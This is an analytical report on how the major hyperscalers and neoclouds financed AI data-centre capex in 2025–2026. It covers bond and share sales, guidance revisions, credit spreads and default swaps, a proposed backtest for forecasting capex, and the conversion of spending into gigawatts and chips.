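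### Guidance and bond sales in 2025 and 2026

For the hyperscalers, the order of events can help separate an early sign of spending from a payment for spending already announced. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Tech*, two analysts at CreditSights, raised their estimate of the five companies' 2026 capex twice in three months, and their revisions show when the news arrived:

| Period | Money raised | News about 2026 capex |
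|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | Dollar bonds: Oracle $18 billion, Meta $30 billion, Alphabet $17.5 billion, Amazon $15 billion | Chalfin and Pugh estimate $600 billion in November |
| January to early February 2026 | Oracle announces a plan to raise up to $50 billion | Amazon, Alphabet and Meta give guidance; Chalfin and Pugh go from $620 billion to $750 billion |
| February and March | Alphabet sells $31.5 billion of bonds, Amazon about $54 billion | No new guidance due until April |
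| June and early July | Alphabet sells shares; Amazon sells another $25 billion of bonds | Guidance is higher at all three companies by the end of July |
| October | Meta announces a $97.5 billion share plan | Meta raises the bottom of its range by $5 billion; Microsoft cuts its figure by $5 billion |

In early 2026 the borrowing came after the guidance. By 9 February, Amazon had said it would spend about $200 billion, and it sold its bonds on 10 and 11 March. A banker at JPMorgan, which led that sale, told CNA that the companies' stated capex budgets were one reason to expect more bonds. He was using capex to forecast borrowing, as Shyam-Sunder and Myers did.

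Autumn 2025 is the best example of bond sales giving an early sign of higher spending. Four companies sold $80.5 billion of dollar bonds in about three months, and the spending guidance that followed was far above expectations. A forecaster who had raised their 2026 estimates after the bond sales would have been right. But the CreditSights analysts, who follow corporate debt, raised theirs by only $20 billion between November and January, then by $130 billion once the guidance was out.

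The individual companies fit this reading less well. Meta borrowed the most of the three that gave guidance, even before counting the bonds for its Louisiana campus, but its guidance surprised Chalfin and Pugh the least. They wrote that Alphabet's and Amazon's guidance "blew away" their estimates, while Meta's beat them.

The first half of 2026 allows a slightly better comparison. These are the bonds each company had sold by early July, beside the change in its guidance, which Fitzgerald recorded in January and July:

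| $ billion | January guidance | Bonds by early July | July guidance | Change at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 92.5 | 220 | +10% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 51.9 | 195–205 | +11% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 25.0 | 130–145 | +10% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 0 | 175 | up to +25% |

Amazon's bond sales equalled 46% of its January guidance, Alphabet's 29% and Meta's 20%, yet all three raised their guidance by about the same proportion. Counting Alphabet's June share sale would put its funding above Amazon's, but the sale had no visible effect on its revision. Four companies over half a year are too little evidence to settle whether financing predicts spending, and Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, which may have been too low. But the heaviest borrowers did not raise their guidance the most, as they should have if large bond sales were a sign of plans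 that companies had not yet announced.

### Microsoft's $170 billion without a bond

Microsoft expects about $170 billion of capex in calendar 2026, nearly a quarter of the total for the four largest spenders. According to Brill, it is the only major hyperscaler that has sold no debt this year. It did not turn to the bond market even when cash was tight. *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in the last three months of 2025, Microsoft's capex including finance leases was $37.5 billion and its operating cash flow was $35.8 billion. Leases use little cash at the start, and the company had savings to draw on. A forecast based on bond sales would have missed all of Microsoft's spending in 2026 and the $5 billion cut in October.

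Microsoft is the extreme case, but the ratio of bond sales to capex also varies widely among the companies that do borrow. By late November, Amazon's 2026 bond sales equaled 45% of its capex guidance, Alphabet's 40% and Meta's 18%. Dividing Meta's $25 billion of bond sales by the three companies' average of 36% would give capex of about $69 billion, roughly half of what Meta expects to spend.

Microsoft's example shows only that a company can build on this scale without selling bonds. A bond sale by Amazon may still help predict Amazon's spending. In a test, Microsoft is mainly useful as a comparison. If its spending rises as quickly as the borrowers' spending, a shared cause, such as customers' orders for AI services, is a better explanation than the bonds.

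### How earlier forecasts did

The 2026 accounts are not complete, so October guidance has to stand in for the final result. The first two rows below cover capex and the others bond sales:

| Forecast | Original figure, $ billion | Latest figure, $ billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, early 2026 | 505 | 560 | +11% |
| Analysts' consensus for 2026, January | about 485 | about 730 in July | +51% |
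| Chalfin and Pugh, dollar bonds in 2026 | 93 | 158 by late November | +70% |
| Morgan Stanley, net new bonds 2025–2028, July 2025 | 200 | 337–350 by late November 2026, before repayments | at least +69% |

Company guidance predicted spending best. Fitzgerald's total for four companies rose from more than $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, but the January figure includes his estimate for Microsoft. The three companies that had given guidance by early February are a cleaner test, and they raised their guidance by 11%.

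That figure may fall slightly when the year's results come out. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by September, so it would have to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its range, 40% more than the $34.9 billion it spent in the third. Together, the four companies need to spend only about as much as they did in the third quarter.

The analysts' consensus, which The Next Web took from Reuters, was much further off. It started the year $155 billion below the total that Fitzgerald compiled from that season's guidance, even though the consensus probably included Oracle and his total did not. Switching from the consensus to guidance would have closed more than 60% of the gap between January's consensus and July's within a few weeks. Early in 2026, a forecaster would have gained far more from this than from anything in the bond data.

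The forecasts of bond sales missed by more than the forecasts of capex. When Chalfin and Pugh raised their capex estimate in February, they still forecast $93 billion of dollar bond sales for the year, but noted that this might prove too low. By late November, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold $158 billion, 70% more than forecast. The five companies' capex is on track to exceed the analysts' January estimate by at least 21%.

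Bonds are harder to forecast because they fill the gap between capex and operating cash flow and, as with the 2027 shortfall, a modest change in capex changes that gap by a much larger percentage. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $120 billion of planned capex needs $20 billion. If it raises capex by 10%, it needs $32 billion, or 60% more. An error in a bank's capex forecast therefore produces a larger percentage error in its bond forecast.

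Whether Bank of America did better depends on which bonds its March forecast of $175 billion covered. Counting bonds in all currencies, the companies had passed that amount by early July. Counting only dollar bonds, they were still 10% short of it in late November, so the forecast may turn out about right.

The most ambitious forecast, Morgan Stanley's *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. It expected the hyperscalers to cover $1.4 trillion from their own cash and the remaining $1.5 trillion to come from private credit ($800 billion), corporate bonds ($200 billion), securities backed by data-centre rents or property ($150 billion), and other sources such as private equity and governments ($350 billion).

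Morgan Stanley's $200 billion forecast for corporate bonds is already out of date, with two years still to run. Hyperscalers sold between $337 billion and $350 billion of bonds from the start of 2025 to late November 2026. The forecast was net of repayments and covered dollar bonds, so a stricter comparison would subtract repayments from the roughly $244 billion of bonds they sold in dollars. That result would be closer to the forecast, but the forecast also covered other technology companies, and Nvidia alone sold $20 billion in June.

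Patkar and colleagues also got the timing wrong. They expected companies to rely first on cash, leases and private deals, and to turn to ordinary bonds later in the period. They believed the hyperscalers could easily borrow more than $500 billion but would be reluctant to, because large debts might hurt their share prices. But Oracle sold its $18 billion bond two months after the report came out.

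Much of the error probably began with the capex estimate. The report forecast that the hyperscalers would spend almost $1.6 trillion over the four years. Chalfin and Pugh's figures imply about $450 billion for 2025 and $750 billion for 2026, so the companies may have spent three quarters of that total by the end of this year. The two groups of analysts may have counted slightly different sets of companies, but that wouldn't explain a gap that large.

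### Designing a fair backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past dates, using only what was known at the time, and checks how well it would have done. Showing that capex rose after bond sales would prove little, since hyperscaler capex has risen in almost every recent quarter. The useful question is whether bond and share sales improve a forecast that already uses guidance and past capex. That requires two models, identical except for the funding data:

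> Baseline: next quarter's capex growth = a + b × latest capex growth + c × growth implied by guidance
>
> With funding: the same, + d × (money raised in the quarter ÷ capex in the quarter)

The forecaster estimates the weights a, b, c and d from past data. At the end of October 2026, for example, the inputs for Alphabet would include its 14% capex growth in the latest quarter. Its guidance left $63–73 billion for the fourth quarter, which implies growth of about 32% at the midpoint. Its funding input would be 56%, the $28.7 billion it raised from notes in the third quarter divided by that quarter's capex. Microsoft's funding input would be zero.

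The forecaster fits both models on the earliest quarters, forecasts the next one, records the errors, then adds that quarter to the data and repeats. If the second model's average forecast error is no smaller than the first's, the funding data do not improve the forecasts. Comparing how well the models fit the quarters used to build them would be misleading, because adding any variable, even a random one, improves that fit.

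The test should use only information that was available on the forecast date. A bond should enter the data on the day the company prices it, and a cash-flow statement on the day the company files it. Guidance should be the figure in effect on the forecast date, not a later revision. Microsoft's guidance includes finance leases, so its capex figure must include them too. The test must exclude financing from the same quarter as the capex, because the cash identity guarantees a close match between them whether or not financing predicts capex.

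Two checks can expose a false result. The first replaces each quarter's bond sales with those of the following quarter. If these later sales "predict" capex just as well, the borrowing is following the spending rather than signalling it in advance. The second uses Kim and Weisbach's idea of examining share sales that raise no money for investment. Alphabet's at-the-market programme, which mostly covers tax on staff shares, should have no relation to its later capex. If there is a relation, the model is probably reflecting the general boom.

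The forecaster should also choose the lag and the measure of financing before looking at the results. Bond sales could plausibly lead capex by one quarter, two quarters or a year, and they could be counted gross or net, with or without share sales. These choices give twelve versions of the test, and with so little data, one of them will probably look impressive by luck.

### Why the data could mislead

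There are only 14 quarters from the second quarter of 2023, when Epoch AI's trend begins, to the third quarter of 2026, and the hyperscalers borrowed heavily in only the last five. By comparison, Philippon had 216 quarters of data, and Shyam-Sunder and Myers had 19 years of data on each of their 157 companies.

Over so short a period, any two steadily rising series look related. Suppose capex grows 14% a quarter, close to that trend, while an unrelated quantity grows 10% a quarter. Over 14 quarters their correlation is 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. The number of people working from home or the price of a cinema ticket would track capex just as well as bond sales if it rose steadily.

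The borrowing pattern is no more reliable as evidence, even though it came in a burst. A variable that is zero for the first nine quarters and one for the last five records only that something began in the autumn of 2025. Yet its correlation with the same capex trend is 0.87, enough to "explain" three quarters of the variation. A new tax rule or chip that arrived in September 2025 would show the same correlation.

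The usual remedy is to compare growth rates instead of levels, which removes the shared trend. Fourteen quarters give 13 growth rates, and a correlation in a sample that small has to exceed about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would probably miss a modest but real signal from bond sales, so finding no significant correlation would not prove that the signal is absent.

Using all five companies gives 65 observations, but they are not independent, because when demand for AI services jumps, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all build more in the same quarter. Subtracting each quarter's average helps by removing these shared changes, which leaves the differences in capex growth between companies. Microsoft is especially useful for comparison because it didn't borrow. Even so, the result would depend heavily on Microsoft and on the few quarters in which the others were borrowing.

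Bond and share sales could improve forecasts most for periods that company guidance doesn't cover. Meta's October sale of ordinary shares, for example, may pay for building in 2027, a year for which it has given no capex figure. But testing year-ahead forecasts requires outcomes from a year after each sale, and the heavy borrowing began in September 2025. So far there is only one full year of outcomes, and nearly everything rose during it.

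Until there is more evidence, guidance is the sensible starting point for forecasting a hyperscaler's capex in the current year. Raising it by about 10% in January would have worked well in 2026, but a single year is weak support for a rule, and Microsoft's October cut shows that revisions can also be downward. A forecaster could start a record now by writing down two sets of fourth-quarter forecasts before the companies report early in 2027, one from guidance alone and one that also uses the autumn's bond and share sales.

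## Judging whether money is the limit on spending

Company guidance is the best starting point for a capex forecast, but it is only a plan, and the company still has to pay for it. One rule covers both easy and scarce money:

> Capex = the smaller of planned spending and (the company's own cash + what investors will supply)

Suppose a hyperscaler has $100 billion of its own cash and plans to spend $120 billion. If investors will supply $50 billion, it raises the $20 billion it needs and carries out its full plan. It would raise the same $20 billion if investors offered $80 billion, because the plan sets the amount. If investors will supply only $10 billion, capex falls to $110 billion, and the amount it raises shows how much investors were willing to supply.

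A neocloud's spending falls much more when investors pull back. With $5 billion of its own cash and a plan to spend $40 billion, it can also build everything if investors offer $50 billion. If they offer only $10 billion, its capex drops to $15 billion. The same drop in investor funding cuts the neocloud's spending by more than 60%, compared with 8% for the hyperscaler.

Those neocloud figures are close to real ones. For the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported adjusted EBITDA of $2.26 billion and interest payments of $846 million, which left about $1.4 billion. One-fourth of its planned capex for the year is about $9.5 billion, so the cash it generated covers roughly 15% of that.

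A list of deals can't show which case holds, because a $10 billion bond looks the same in both. Comparing the amount raised with its price helps:

| | Spreads steady or narrower | Spreads wider |
|---|---|---|
| More money raised | Investors are keen, and plans set the amount | Companies want more, and investors charge more to supply it |
| Less money raised | Companies need less | Investors are pulling back, and funding may cap spending |

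### What each sign measures

In July, CNA reported that the median credit spread on 5- to 7-year bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had risen from 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in 2025 to 60 in 2026. The median on bonds longer than 20 years had risen from 108.5 to 118. An extra 10 basis points on a $25 billion bond costs $25 million a year, which is about what Amazon spends on capex in an hour. Spreads of this size will not stop a hyperscaler from building, but they show that investors want more compensation as bond supply grows.

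Yields are a worse guide than spreads because they also rise when government bond yields do. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, the average yield on investment-grade technology bonds reached about 6% in the autumn, 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Hyperscaler spreads rose much less, so higher government bond yields probably caused most of the increase. Spreads, in turn, also move with the wider bond market. Spreads on the hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 have widened by an average of 23 basis points since each sale, against 15 since January for American investment-grade bonds overall, according to Elbalad News' *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تتجه لخفض اقتراضها من سوق السندات الأمريكية في 2027* (2026). About 8 basis points of the rise are therefore specific to the hyperscalers.

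The new-issue concession avoids this problem. It is the extra yield a company offers on a new bond compared with its existing ones, so changes in government yields or in the company's own risk mostly cancel out. The median concession on hyperscaler deals rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, although CNA's latest figure came from a single Amazon deal. Existing bondholders also lose when new debt widens spreads. The investment firm Sage Advisory estimated that Amazon's $25 billion sale in July widened the spread on one of its 30-year bonds by about 20 basis points.

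The cover ratio measures orders directly. Apollo put the ratio for hyperscaler bonds at nearly five in February and below two in July. Sources differ on individual deals. CNA gives 3.4 for Amazon's March sale and 1.6 for its July sale, while FactSet gives 3.2 and 2.5. The figures may differ because some investors withdrew orders as the banks lowered the yield on offer.

The ratio of orders to bonds sold also falls when a deal gets bigger, so it helps to compare orders in dollars. If Amazon sold no other dollar bonds in between, its March sale was about $38 billion and drew orders of between $122 billion and $129 billion. In July, orders were between $40 billion and $63 billion, a fall of about half or more within four months. The July sale was also smaller, so deal size doesn't explain the lower ratio. Part of the fall in orders may be harmless, because investors often ask for more than they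 want when they expect the banks to cut back their orders. A sale is in trouble only when the ratio approaches one.

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay. On 25 November, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 1,314 basis points a year, or $131,400 for every $1 million, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German-language market summary. Traders often assume that lenders would recover 40% after a default and lose the other 60%. The premium then implies this chance of default:

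> Yearly default rate = 13.14% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 22%
>
> Chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−0.22 × 5) ≈ 67%

That is close to the 68% that Reuters calculated. The same calculation gives about 26% for Oracle, whose swaps cost 356 basis points, and 7.5% for Alphabet, at 93.7. A one-in-thirteen chance of Alphabet defaulting by 2031 seems too high, so the premium must also reflect other things, such as banks buying protection so that they can lend more, and a market so thin that a few trades can move prices. The price of a swap is therefore a poor estimate of default risk, but changes in the price over time are more useful. Oracle's swaps cost about 298 basis points in early November, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026), so their price rose by almost a fifth in under three weeks.

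Ratings change more slowly than swap prices. S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB− on 9 July, citing its rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Swaps on lower-rated hyperscalers had already been more expensive for months, as BIS noted in March. Ratings matter most near the boundary with junk. Oracle is now one notch above junk at S&P, and many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt, so another cut could suddenly reduce the number of possible lenders. The other four hyperscalers are far from junk, with total debt of about one year's EBITDA or less.

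Share prices show how shareholders judge the spending. On 21 October Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion. Its shares fell 6.1% the next day and the cost of insuring its debt hit a new high, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026). A week later Oracle's shares rose nearly 11% after it promised to limit outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026). Shareholders were rewarding restraint, which makes selling new shares more expensive for companies with ambitious building plans.

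### Three views of the limit

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute. Its best evidence is the debt behind Anthropic's buildout. Investors committed much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, passing an annualised $47 billion by May, and some accepted the risk of Anthropic and its chips without Broadcom's backstop. Epoch AI expects each loan that performs well to make the next one larger and cheaper.

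The earlier history of neocloud debt also supports this view. In late 2025, a North Dakota data centre leased to CoreWeave paid about 10% to borrow. By June 2026 the same project paid 7%, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had fallen 49% from its December peak, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*. A forecaster who lowered their neocloud capex forecast during that scare would have been wrong. In April, Morningstar analyst Luke Yang told Fortune (2026) that financing should not hold back neoclouds' growth.

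A successful $35 billion loan shows that the structure works, but not that investors can fund twenty of them. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the Anthropic chip loan to be the first of a series covering more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the first loan's price of up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would need up to $690 billion for chips alone, or more than $300 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. Goldman Sachs expects all project borrowing in 2027, investment-grade and junk together, to reach $300 billion.

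Brill, a credit investor at Invesco, writes that the pace of building depends in part on debt markets staying open to new debt. He has seen no damage to the wider market, where spreads are still below 80 basis points. He argues that investors have become choosier, preferring finished buildings, faster repayment and stronger leases. Brill is also holding back cash to invest at higher yields, so he benefits if borrowers accept that money is scarce.

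Even so, other investors and lenders report hard limits on how much they can hold. The hyperscalers' share of the American investment-grade bond index has almost doubled in two years, to 5.3%. Aviva Investors' head of investment-grade credit told Elbalad News that the market can't absorb $25 billion a quarter from each of the five companies without disruption. That would total $500 billion a year, compared with Goldman's forecast of $440 billion for 2027. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to its lending limit for the sector and needed up to five months to sell old loans to make room for new ones.

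A third group thinks that power, chips and construction run out before money does. Their best evidence is that Microsoft, the company with the most spare cash, cut its guidance in October because of late deliveries, while Amazon and Alphabet kept theirs despite negative free cash flow (Fitzgerald). The rating agency Moody's finds that suppliers have sold almost all the memory for AI systems through 2028 and that a grid connection can take up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). If those are the limits, another $50 billion of bonds would mostly raise the price of memory.

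But late construction can also cause a shortage of money. Oracle sent a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contract, so that it could defer payments if a data centre in New Mexico was late. Lenders then looked harder at similar clauses, and one hedge fund turned down a deal because the tenant could leave after a three-month delay. In late November S&P downgraded the bonds of Edged Compute, a developer whose Chicago site won't open until 2028 because of delays to power lines. A shortage of money can also look like late construction, since a developer that loses its lender delivers late too. There is no sign that this happened to Microsoft's suppliers, but it would not be visible from guidance alone.

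### The squeeze of autumn 2026

The trouble began in the first half of October, when AI shares fell worldwide. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, shelved its stock-market listing three days after it started marketing the shares, and shares in South Korea's Elice fell more than 32% on their first day of trading. By 22 October, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 were trading at about 79 cents on the dollar, a yield of roughly 16%, according to *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026).

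On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He expected most of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge. Musk has a stake in this market, because he runs SpaceX, which owns AI data centres. The next day SpaceX confirmed a $40 billion deal in which Apollo will finance Nvidia-based servers for five years, starting in the first half of 2027. Financial Express reported that Broadcom had announced $63 billion of debt, supplied by Blackstone and three banks, for a project company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

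These deals don't contradict Musk, because SpaceX earns money from rockets and satellites, and Broadcom guarantees an amount equal to the banks' share of the Anthropic financing. They also support Epoch AI, because a lab backed by a strong supplier raised almost twice as much during a squeeze as it had in the first chip loan. But investors demanded a higher premium to hold Broadcom's debt than that of four other large chipmakers. Its median bond spread was 123 basis points, the highest of the five in a Reuters comparison, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, expects finding investors who will take more risk on the same few guarantors to become a bigger problem than finding guarantors.

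Musk's claim was too strong for the neoclouds, which could still borrow, but on worse terms. Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi in October, but has to repay it within a year. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said that some sources of debt had temporarily become unavailable and that customer advances would help pay for its next gigawatt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened*. Another neocloud, Volta, raised a $5 billion loan at a yield above 11% after its banks offered steeper discounts.

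The amounts raised suggest that investors did pull back from riskier borrowers. Data-centre developers and neoclouds had sold about $37 billion of junk bonds in 2026 by the start of December, more than four times the 2025 total, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026). White & Case had already counted $26.6 billion by the end of April. If the two counts cover roughly the same bonds, monthly sales then fell from almost $7 billion to about $1.5 billion while average yields rose to nearly 10%, which is what we would expect when funding is scarce.

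Investment-grade borrowers did not always raise as much as they sought. QTS, a data-centre operator owned by Blackstone, began trying to borrow $800 million privately on 26 October and settled for about $300 million. Some investors wanted a higher yield, and others already held as much QTS debt as they could. Blackstone refused to pay more because a high yield on this deal would have become a benchmark for its other borrowing, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which relays Bloomberg reporting.

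The final deal included a seven-year note at 245 basis points over benchmark rates. Investors wanted a higher spread to lend the rest of the $800 million QTS had sought, so the published spread understated what the full amount would have cost. A forecaster who recorded only the completed deal would have missed most of the bad news. The effect on construction was small, though, because QTS wanted the money to replace a bank loan. That loan now stays in place and ties up the banks' capacity to lend.

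### What neoclouds did next

When CoreWeave reported its results on 10 November, its bonds were in distress, yet it raised its 2026 capex forecast from $35–39 billion to $37–39 billion because it is installing equipment sooner than planned. Its shares rose almost 20% the next day, but its market value of $31.6 billion was still less than a year of its capex, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave therefore could not pay for its plans by selling shares alone.

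CoreWeave can keep building because lenders charge it much less for secured debt than for unsecured debt. By early December its unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5%, but it expected its next loan, secured on Nvidia chips, to cost 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the equipment's cost. Lenders seem confident in the chips and the customer contracts, and much less confident in what would be left for other creditors if the company failed.

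For the rest, CoreWeave is relying on customers and suppliers. It expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. Chief executive Michael Intrator said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most spending in 2027, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave plans less than $5 billion of parent-company debt through 2027. Its capex therefore depends on customers' willingness to pay early, which bond data do not capture.

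Critics doubt that even the cheaper loans make sense. The short seller Jim Chanos puts CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%, well below 7%. If he is right, the secured lenders will eventually worry too. The results did not resolve these doubts, as CoreWeave's 2031 bonds fell to about 74 cents on the dollar by 25 November.

The raised guidance is also weaker evidence against a funding squeeze than it looks, because CoreWeave probably arranged most of the money for its 2026 equipment before October. A shortage of new funding should appear first in loan terms, then in orders, and perhaps two or three quarters later in capex. Capex guidance for 2027 will be a much better test.

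### Different borrowers, different forecasts

CNA's figures for the three months to early December show how far apart the borrowers are:

| Borrower | Median widening in spread, basis points | How to forecast capex |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | Start from guidance and allow for late deliveries |
| Oracle | 178 | Treat its limit on new financing as a cap |
| Data-centre projects | 118 | Check the tenant and the power supply before counting a project |
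| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 | Add up committed loans, prepayments and its own cash |

The median for projects doesn't show the large differences between tenants. Spreads widened by 61 basis points on bonds for a data centre leased to Amazon, and by 290 on bonds for a campus leased to CoreWeave.

Higher interest rates hurt these projects more than hyperscalers because a landlord's rent is often fixed for many years. Yields on the highest-rated bonds backed by data-centre rent rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to almost 7%. That adds about $20 million a year in interest on $1 billion of debt, with no extra rent to cover it.

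For the four strongest companies, equipment and deliveries look like the tighter limit on spending through early 2027. They can still raise money, although they are starting to change where they get it. On 1 December Amazon priced $13 billion of convertible bonds at an interest rate of 0.75%. Investors accept such a low rate because they can exchange the bonds for shares, so the rate understates what the money costs Amazon. Amazon also expects to spend $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit dilution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* (2026). Spread over the bonds' three years, that adds about 3.4 percentage points a year to the cost, and shareholders could still face some dilution.

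Banks disagree about whether hyperscalers will sell more or fewer ordinary bonds in 2027. Citigroup expects their dollar bond sales to fall by more than 10%, and Barclays expects a fall of up to 12.3% across all currencies. Goldman expects a rise from about $300 billion to $440 billion. The companies are likely to need more money as their free cash flow heads for its low point, so a fall in bond sales would be better explained by investors reaching their limits and companies turning to other sources.

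Such a cap might let the hyperscalers sell only $300 billion of debt in 2027, instead of the $440 billion that Goldman expects. If they replaced none of the missing $140 billion, capex would fall 12%, from the central estimate of $1,150 billion to about $1,010 billion. They would almost certainly replace some of it with convertible bonds, share sales or savings. Meta's October share plan could still bring in up to $85 billion, though that would help only Meta. A cut of around 5% seems more likely than the full 12%.

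Neoclouds matter less to total spending than their press coverage suggests. CoreWeave's planned capex is about 5% of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend, so halving it would cut the combined total by less than 3%. Tighter financing for the developers who build for hyperscalers would reduce spending more, because the buildings they lease out could be worth $140–190 billion a year, according to the rough estimate from future rents.

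### A checklist

- Compare the amount raised with the spread. Less borrowing at wider spreads suggests scarce funds, and less borrowing at narrower spreads suggests smaller needs.
- Look for deals that companies shrank, postponed or abandoned. They reveal a shortage that the prices of completed deals can hide.
- Compare one company's secured and unsecured debt. If secured loans also fall far below face value, lenders have begun to doubt the chips or the contracts.
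- Convert cover ratios into dollars of orders, and treat a ratio near one as a warning that the next sale could fail.
- Check the length of new loans. A company that could borrow for five years and now gets one year has less secure funding, even at the same interest rate.
- Work out how long the company could keep building on its own cash and on loans that lenders have already committed. If the answer is less than a year, forecast from the funding. If it is longer, start from the plan.
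- When a company cuts its guidance, find out whether it blames funding or deliveries, and whether its landlords can still borrow.

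## Converting dollars into chips, power and dates

Even a good forecast of 2027 capex is only a sum of money, and the computing capacity that a dollar buys changes from one generation of chips to the next. The conversion takes four steps:

> AI capex = total capex × AI share
>
> Gigawatts = AI capex ÷ cost per gigawatt
>
> Accelerators = gigawatts × accelerators per gigawatt
>
> Calculations per second = accelerators × speed of each one

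Bank of America (BofA) reportedly expects the five hyperscalers to spend $1,163 billion in 2027. If 75% of that goes to AI, the AI share is $872 billion, which would buy 17 to 19 gigawatts at $45–50 billion a gigawatt.

### How much of the spending is for AI

The 75% figure comes from a weak source, a consultancy's blog post. Meticulous Research's *The AI Infrastructure Imperative* attributes nearly 75% of hyperscaler capex, around $450 billion, to AI infrastructure, which implies a total of about $600 billion. Goldman Sachs has a clearer method. According to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026*, it counts all hyperscaler capex above the 2022 level as AI spending because its equity analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI.

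The hyperscalers spent $159 billion in 2022, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If non-AI spending stays at that level, AI accounts for 74% of a $600 billion total, so the consultancy's share was reasonable for a year of that size. The AI share would be 80% at $777 billion, Vanguard's figure for 2026, and 86% at $1,163 billion. Because the share rises with the total, a forecaster who holds it at 75% will increasingly undercount AI spending.

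The 86% is probably too high, because other spending has also grown since 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capex was for its cloud business, by Fitzgerald's count. At that rate, the other $27.6 billion, which includes warehouses, would be $110 billion a year, more than two thirds of what all five companies spent in 2022. An AI share between 75% and 86% gives AI spending of $872 billion to $1,004 billion for 2027.

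### Servers and buildings

AI capex pays for equipment that lasts a few years and buildings that last decades. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. In the third quarter, Alphabet put 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. At Microsoft, short-lived assets made up about 75% of capex, up from 50% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期！* from 聯合新聞網.

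Computing equipment makes up roughly 68% to 78% of the cost of a finished AI data centre, depending on the estimate. A company that spends a much smaller share of its capex on computing equipment is probably putting up buildings to fill later, so its capex takes longer to become compute. A company at the top of the range may be filling buildings it finished earlier or rents from others. Microsoft rents a lot of capacity, so its 75% share partly reflects other companies' construction.

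### What a gigawatt costs

Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some analysts use IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, while others use site power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts site power at about 1.3 times IT power and estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The cost per gigawatt of site power is closer to $30 billion, because some of that power goes to overheads instead of servers.

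The loans for Anthropic's TPU systems and for the five Fluidstack sites give an estimate from actual deals:

> Chips: $34.5 billion ÷ 1 gigawatt = $34.5 billion per gigawatt
>
> Buildings: $15.2 billion ÷ 1.43 gigawatts = $10.6 billion per gigawatt
>
> Total ≈ $45 billion per gigawatt

This is rough because the loans leave out the money the developers put in themselves. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) cites an estimate from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield that a new data centre in the United States or Canada costs an average of $17.6 million per megawatt without chips, 21% more than in late 2024. If the five sites cost that much, the total would be about $52 billion per gigawatt.

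The two gigawatt counts may also differ. If the chip loan paid for enough TPU systems to fill all 1.43 gigawatts, the chips would cost only $24 billion per gigawatt and the total would fall to about $35 billion. That is unlikely, because the brokerage Bernstein estimates that a system built on Google's seventh-generation TPU costs about $2.69 million and draws 80 kilowatts, or $33.6 billion per gigawatt (东方财富网, *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, 2026). If Anthropic is getting that model, the loan buys just over 1 gigawatt of chips, and someone still has to finance the chips for the remaining space in the buildings.

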